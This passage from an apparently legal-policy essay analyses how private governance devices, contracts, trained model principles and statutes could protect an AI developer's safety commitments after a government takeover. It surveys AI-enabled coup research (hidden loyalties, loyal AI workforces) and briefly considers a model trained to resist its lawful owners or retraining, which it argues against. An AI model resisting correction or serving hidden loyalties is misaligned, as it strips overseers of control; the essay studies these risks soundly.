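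A conservator of Harrow would inherit the license along with its restrictions, and would probably have to accept them to keep using the model. Congress could avoid this by putting the trust into conservatorship too.

Divided ownership is also hard to maintain as technology changes. Harrow's engineers would keep training new models, and the license would have to specify who owned each one. If Harrow owned them, the trust's rights would soon cover only an obsolete model, but if the trust owned them, investors would be putting billions of dollars into models the company didn't own.

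OpenAI's license to Microsoft once had a similar limit. It excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had achieved it. The limit ended without a takeover because both companies wanted a new deal. As part of the October 2025 restructuring, they extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI and assigned an expert panel to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached it.

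### Carried-over terms

A company that expects to sell its models, or license them to a government, can use the contract to bind the buyer to the company's promises. Harrow's sale agreement might forbid automated targeting, require any later buyer to accept the same rule, and name the trust as a party that can sue. The trust could then enforce the rule even after losing its vote at Harrow. This should work fairly well against a private buyer, because a court can order the buyer to stop violating the rule.

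Courts rarely issue such orders against the federal government in contract cases. A company must normally take a large contract claim to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money. The government can also change the law after signing. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later banned it. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking the promise, but the banks could claim only damages.

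Money damages protect a savings bank better than they protect a safety mission. If the Pentagon broke the rule on targeting, Harrow might have no financial loss to recover. The contract could set a sum in advance, but courts reject agreed damages that look like a penalty, and a rich government might simply pay the sum and break the rule anyway.

Practical contract terms would do more. The contract could keep the model on Harrow's computers, where its staff could see how the military used it and block forbidden uses. OpenAI kept this kind of control in its Pentagon agreement. Harrow's contract should also say that the restrictions continue after it ends, because the government can usually cancel a procurement contract whenever it likes and might still have a copy of the model.

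None of these terms would stop a later order, and a government that takes a company without its consent doesn't sign an agreement that could include them. Carried-over terms therefore protect commitments mainly when the government wants a deal and the company can still refuse.

### Principles trained into the model

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance may go on refusing after a change of owner, which could protect the company's commitment even if its governance has failed and no court intervenes.

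The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic gives its official decision-making processes the final say on safety. It says it has this authority because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom.

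The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or otherwise compromised the usual chain of authority, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining.

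These instructions distinguish between lawful and unlawful takeovers. If soldiers seized Anthropic's data centers in defiance of a court, Claude would have grounds to stop helping them. If the government lawfully bought the company and elected new directors, those directors would control Anthropic's official processes. Claude could still refuse a particular request as illegitimate, but it would have much less reason to reject the new owners' authority as a whole. Claude might be unable to tell which situation it was in, since the people running a model largely control the information it receives.

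OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's "Inside our approach to the Model Spec" called it the company's "formal framework for model behavior" and opposed AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026) explained that OpenAI had reorganized the document around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent, followed by harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, subject to human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A government that controlled OpenAI could change those boundaries.

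A new controller would not have to keep either document, because a company can revise its published policies. The controller could then retrain the model to match, and Anthropic trains Claude not to resist retraining.

Anthropic accepts that Claude may stay passive in cases where resisting retraining by a bad government would have been right. A model that resisted would have to decide for itself which governments were bad. If its training had gone wrong, it might also resist the people trying to repair it. Anthropic considers that danger too great while nobody can reliably check a model's values.

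A model's trained principles still offer some protection, because its refusals stay in place until someone orders retraining and finds engineers to do it.

Outsiders can also test models against the published documents. If Claude suddenly began helping with requests that its constitution rules out, researchers could notice and ask who had changed the model. This would work only for models the public can use. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialized one, and outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network.

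### The devices compared

Private devices are most effective against control agreements, because an agreement is the only form of takeover that needs someone's consent. The table covers cases in which a company adopted each device before any threat appeared and any order is valid.

| Device | Compulsion order | Control agreement | Taking or conservatorship | What it could preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
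| Consent lock | No effect | Strong, if it covers contracts and mergers | Passes to whoever acquires the veto | Control |
| Duress clause and named successors | No effect on the order | Delays consent given under threat | Little effect on a share in a US company | Control, for a time |
| Share that loses its votes when taken | No effect | Little effect | Helps if the remaining votes are in friendly hands; a statute could cancel it | Control by the remaining voters |
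| Relocation | Little effect on US staff and computers | Little effect | Protects assets already abroad | The entity and its foreign business |
| Divided ownership | Weak, because those who comply have legal protection | Strong, because the government needs a second agreement | Raises the price, unless the government takes both bodies | Commitments, or money for the mission body |
| Carried-over terms | No effect | Useful, especially if the company keeps technical control | None without a signed agreement | Commitments, or a claim for damages |
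| Principles trained into the model | Useful, unless the order requires retraining | Useful, unless the agreement allows retraining | Last until the new controller retrains the model | Commitments, for a time |

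## Whether private commitments should outlast a lawful takeover

A valid act of Congress overrides most private protections. A company might want stronger ones, but it is far from obvious that anyone should, because a trust that could defeat an act of Congress would have more power over AI than the voters who elected Congress.

### The case against survival

The argument runs as follows:

1. An elected government answers to voters, who can remove it.
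2. Trustees and founders do not answer to voters.
3. People who answer to the public should have the final say over a technology as powerful as frontier AI.
4. A structure that can resist a lawful takeover therefore puts private power above democratic power.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose splitting each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side, as it oversees national laboratories, and the data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities. They argue that market incentives have already drawn both companies away from their missions, and that public ownership would return them to those missions. If they are right, a board or trust charged with protecting the mission would have little reason to resist. However, they propose this only if the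 companies fail in the financial markets, and investors have so far valued Anthropic highly.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes a harder line in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls this "a sovereignty question" and writes that the owners should get nothing. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, concedes that the Defense Production Act may not allow outright nationalization. It suggests paying the companies so little that the purchase falls just short of confiscation, reviving the Act's lapsed power to requisition property, and perhaps adding justices to the Supreme Court to overturn *Youngstown*.

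Taking the companies without paying for them would violate the Constitution's requirement of just compensation, so that part of Ackerman's plan would be unlawful under current law. Getting rid of *Youngstown* would also let every later president, including those Ackerman would oppose, seize private property without Congress's approval.

The Pentagon relied on a similar premise in its dispute with Anthropic, when it insisted that a supplier may not limit lawful military use. Ackerman hopes a takeover could move the industry away from military work, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on that work. The argument from accountability supports whichever policy the government of the day prefers, even one that drops every safety commitment the company has made.

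The second premise is mostly true. The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception, because the two attorneys general who supervise it are elected.

The first premise has influential supporters. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court reasoned that when one president is responsible for the whole executive branch, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly when it let the administration keep control of the United States Institute of Peace, writing that "the people elected the President, not the removed board members".

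But much military and intelligence use of AI is secret, so voters cannot judge it. A president in his second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Elections are also slow compared with AI development, since developers replace their best models within months.

The conclusion also applies to fewer structures than it seems to. If Harrow AI's trust refuses to sign an agreement that would let the military use its model for automated targeting, officials can still ask Congress for a law. The trust has only made the government go to elected representatives, who make the final decision. The argument is much stronger against something that would keep working after Congress had acted, such as a model trained to resist its lawful owners. Anthropic does not train Claude to resist in this way.

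### How a lawful takeover could remove the last check

The main argument for letting private commitments survive a lawful takeover comes from research on coups. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties that auditors fail to detect, and exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

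*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same problem in police forces and armies. A government normally has to avoid antagonizing its security forces, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automating these forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew large enough to matter.

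A state could take over an AI company lawfully and still abuse the power it gains. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes military coups from "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks on their power. A president could get a statute passed, pay a fair price for Harrow, elect new directors by a valid vote, and then use its models to monitor his opponents under a broad reading of surveillance law. A court might find each step lawful. If Harrow's trust still chose the directors, those directors would be among the few people left who could refuse to let the models be used this way.

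The same research gives as much reason to distrust AI companies. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the coup researchers' view that leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk of building secret loyalties into AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers gradually use their unrestricted access to their company's next model to gain power. The extreme outcome in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is that a single country, company or person ends up with almost all global power.

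A board or trust meant to protect a company's mission is useful against a coup only if it is independent of both the company's leaders and the government. OpenAI's overlapping boards weaken that independence, as does the reported power of Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the company's benefit trust.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access with several stakeholders, and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. By that standard, taking over one of five developers is much less dangerous than merging all five into a national program. Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to avoid the duplicate training runs of competing companies. That would save money and energy but could also leave the country with fewer independent suppliers.

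### Opponents of state control who are not defending trusts

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes nationalization because he trusts markets. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects both outright ownership and milder arrangements such as equity stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition, innovation and free speech would suffer. He would rather deal with AI's problems through taxes or regulations that apply to everyone. His objection would cover even a carefully designed takeover, but it gives no special reason to preserve a mission trust, since a company with ordinary profit-seeking owners would satisfy him just as well.

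Mike Masnick objects to how the Trump administration has pursued its proposed stakes in AI companies. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes them as a president "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". He also asks how the public would ever receive the money, and accuses technology investors of hypocrisy for attacking Biden's mild AI policies and then staying silent about Trump's demands. He accepts that there may be interesting questions about sharing AI's wealth. Much of his criticism would not apply to a law that Congress had debated openly and that treated every developer equally, though almost all of Thierer's still would.

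The companies may be less opposed than either writer. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory" but that a close partnership with governments was very important.

### Private bodies or public law

Schneier and Sanders want a check on the companies, and the coup researchers want a check on both the companies and the government. The central disagreement is over whether a private body or public law should check the government.

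Because a private body is already inside the company, its directors may learn of a dangerous use months before a judge or a congressional committee does, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the public did not elect them, and they have to obey a valid order.

Public law binds the government itself, and elected representatives write it, but it is hard to enforce. Court cases take time, Congress may not want to confront a president from its majority party, and the officials who are supposed to apply the law mostly work for the president.

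How useful a private commitment is depends on how far the government still obeys the law. If Congress and the courts are working normally, a trust's veto adds little and somewhat reduces democratic control. A president who ignores the courts will ignore the trust as well. A trust can do the most good when officials demand things that no statute clearly authorizes but would still back down if they lost in court. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic was arguably such a case.

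This is a reason to let mission bodies insist on a statute, and to write into it the protections that should apply after a takeover. Congress could keep the company's limits on use, appoint independent directors, require reports, give someone a right to sue and set an end date. But the Supreme Court has just made one of these measures much harder.

### Independent directors after *Trump v. Slaughter*

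Suppose Congress takes over Harrow and puts it under five directors, whom the president can dismiss only for neglect or misconduct. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the same protection in 1914, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. In *Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three.

The majority held that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power. The FTC clearly exercised it, because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. Managing an AI company is not obviously an exercise of executive power. But the D.C. Circuit had already found that the Institute of Peace exercised it through its work abroad, and supplying models to the military would probably count too.

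Losing the protection could leave Harrow worse off than if Congress had never passed the law. A court usually strikes down an invalid limit on dismissals and leaves the rest of the statute in force. The president would then keep the power to run Harrow and could replace the directors who were meant to restrain him. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority. Congress gave independent agencies enormous powers, he wrote, and now "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent quoted by Talking Points Memo, described "a President who emerges with far greater power than ever before".

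Congress could reduce this danger by providing that the takeover ends if a court strikes down the directors' protection from dismissal by the president. Courts ask whether Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose members the president can dismiss, and an explicit clause should answer that question. No court has considered such a clause in an AI law.

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. President Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices upheld the governors' protection and held that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing. They also confirmed that a court can keep a governor in office during her lawsuit. Other officials have had mixed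 results:

| Official | In office during her lawsuit? | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | Yes | Her protection is valid, and she did not get proper notice or a hearing |
| Shira Perlmutter, Register of Copyrights | Yes | Left a lower court's order in place without ruling on the merits |
| Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board | No | Her board probably exercises considerable executive power |
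| Cathy Harris, Merit Systems Protection Board | No | The same |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | No, once the Supreme Court intervened | Her protection is unconstitutional |

The Federal Reserve exception depends on history. The government owned part of the First Bank of the United States, but the bank's directors answered only to private stockholders. An AI company with a public stake and privately chosen directors would somewhat resemble it. However, the Court was concerned with keeping politics out of monetary policy, and the first Congress set no such precedent for AI. Harrow's lawyers could try the comparison, but they should not rely on it.

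### Directors the government does not choose

A safer design would avoid the removal question by letting someone other than the government choose most of the directors. If Congress took three of Harrow's seven seats and left four to the trust, Harrow would not meet the D.C. Circuit's test for a government corporation. The trust's directors would probably not be federal officers, and *Slaughter* would not apply to them. But the government would have to accept less than full control, and Congress could not give those four directors power to regulate other companies.

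Declaring a company independent may not be enough. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to distribute federal money to public radio and television, and let the president appoint its directors. According to CPB's complaint (2025), the statute also provides that CPB is not a government agency and that its directors are not federal officers.

President Trump dismissed three directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in April 2025. His administration had recently taken control of the boards of the Institute of Peace and the Kennedy Center, a performing arts center in Washington (Michigan Public, 2025). CPB sued, but in June a judge declined to block the dismissals because Trump probably had the authority to make them. The judge also noted that CPB had since changed its bylaws (Sullivan, 2025, *DC Judge Won't Intervene In CPB Board Firings*). The new bylaws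 required the votes of two-thirds of the other directors to remove a director. CPB took the ruling as recognition of its independence. The Justice Department (2025) then sued to oust the three directors, arguing that the Constitution gave the president power to remove them.

The dispute over CPB's board soon mattered much less because Congress took back $1.1 billion set aside for public media and CPB went out of business, according to Michigan Public (2026). An AI company under public control would be just as vulnerable if it depended on Congress for computing power. A trust could keep its board seats but end up overseeing a company that could no longer train a model.

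### Voting rules, reports and lawsuits

Congress can also make it harder for directors to act, whoever appoints them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules.

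Suppose four of Harrow's five government-appointed directors must agree to lift the rule against automated targeting, and no more than three can belong to one party. If two directors opposed the president, he could dismiss them, but the remaining three could not lift the rule. He would need the Senate to confirm a replacement who agreed with him. That might not be difficult, since he could look for a sympathetic independent.

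A voting rule like this protects only the status quo. If four directors also had to agree before Harrow could withdraw a dangerous model, two loyal directors could keep the model running. To prevent this, Congress would have to require many votes to lift a safety limit but few to pause a model.

The limit would be more secure in a statute than in any of Harrow's own documents. If Congress banned automated targeting without a human decision, the Pentagon could not remove the ban by changing a directive or negotiating a new contract. A president might claim that the ban interfered with his command of the armed forces, but the claim would be weak under *Youngstown* because he would be defying Congress.

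Someone still has to notice if the military breaks the rule. Under *Slaughter*, Congress can still create bodies that investigate and inform it, as long as they do not exercise executive power. Inspectors working for Congress could examine Harrow's models and records, including classified ones, and report to the intelligence committees. They could not order Harrow to stop anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Someone else would have to act on their findings.

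A right to sue could provide that. Congress would have to waive the government's immunity and let judges issue injunctions, because money would do little to undo a forbidden use of a model. It would also have to choose the plaintiff carefully. Federal courts require plaintiffs to have been injured themselves, even when Congress has given them a right to sue, so a citizen who only disapproved of automated targeting would probably fail. Harrow's trust would have a better claim if the statute left it with something to lose, such as its board seats or a license to the models. The law could also direct courts to hear such cases quickly, which would be much better than the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac statute, which hardly lets judges intervene.

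### Repeal and end dates

A later Congress can repeal any of these protections, because one Congress cannot bind the next. If the president supports repeal, simple majorities in both houses could remove the limits on use and leave the rest of the takeover in place, though the Senate minority could often delay a vote. Ending a takeover that the president wants to continue is much harder, because he could veto the bill and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Gorsuch made the same point about taking powers back from agencies after *Slaughter*.

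An end date puts the burden on those who want to extend the takeover. If the government's authority over Harrow expired after two years, the president would need both houses to renew it, and 218 representatives could end the takeover by voting no. This check would not depend on a court or on an independent official whom the president could dismiss.

The railroads show that an end date can work. A 1918 law required federal control of the railroads to end within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification, and the companies got them back in March 1920. Congress set no end date for the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have lasted far longer.

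Congress could still renew a takeover out of habit, or inside a funding bill that members could hardly reject over one provision, as it did with the Defense Production Act. The law could require a separate vote on each renewal, although a later Congress could drop that requirement. The law should also specify what the government must give back. A railroad was still useful to its owners when they got it back after two years, but Harrow would need the latest models, its staff and enough computing power to train a successor. The government would also have to delete its own copies of the models, and someone would have to be able to check that it had.
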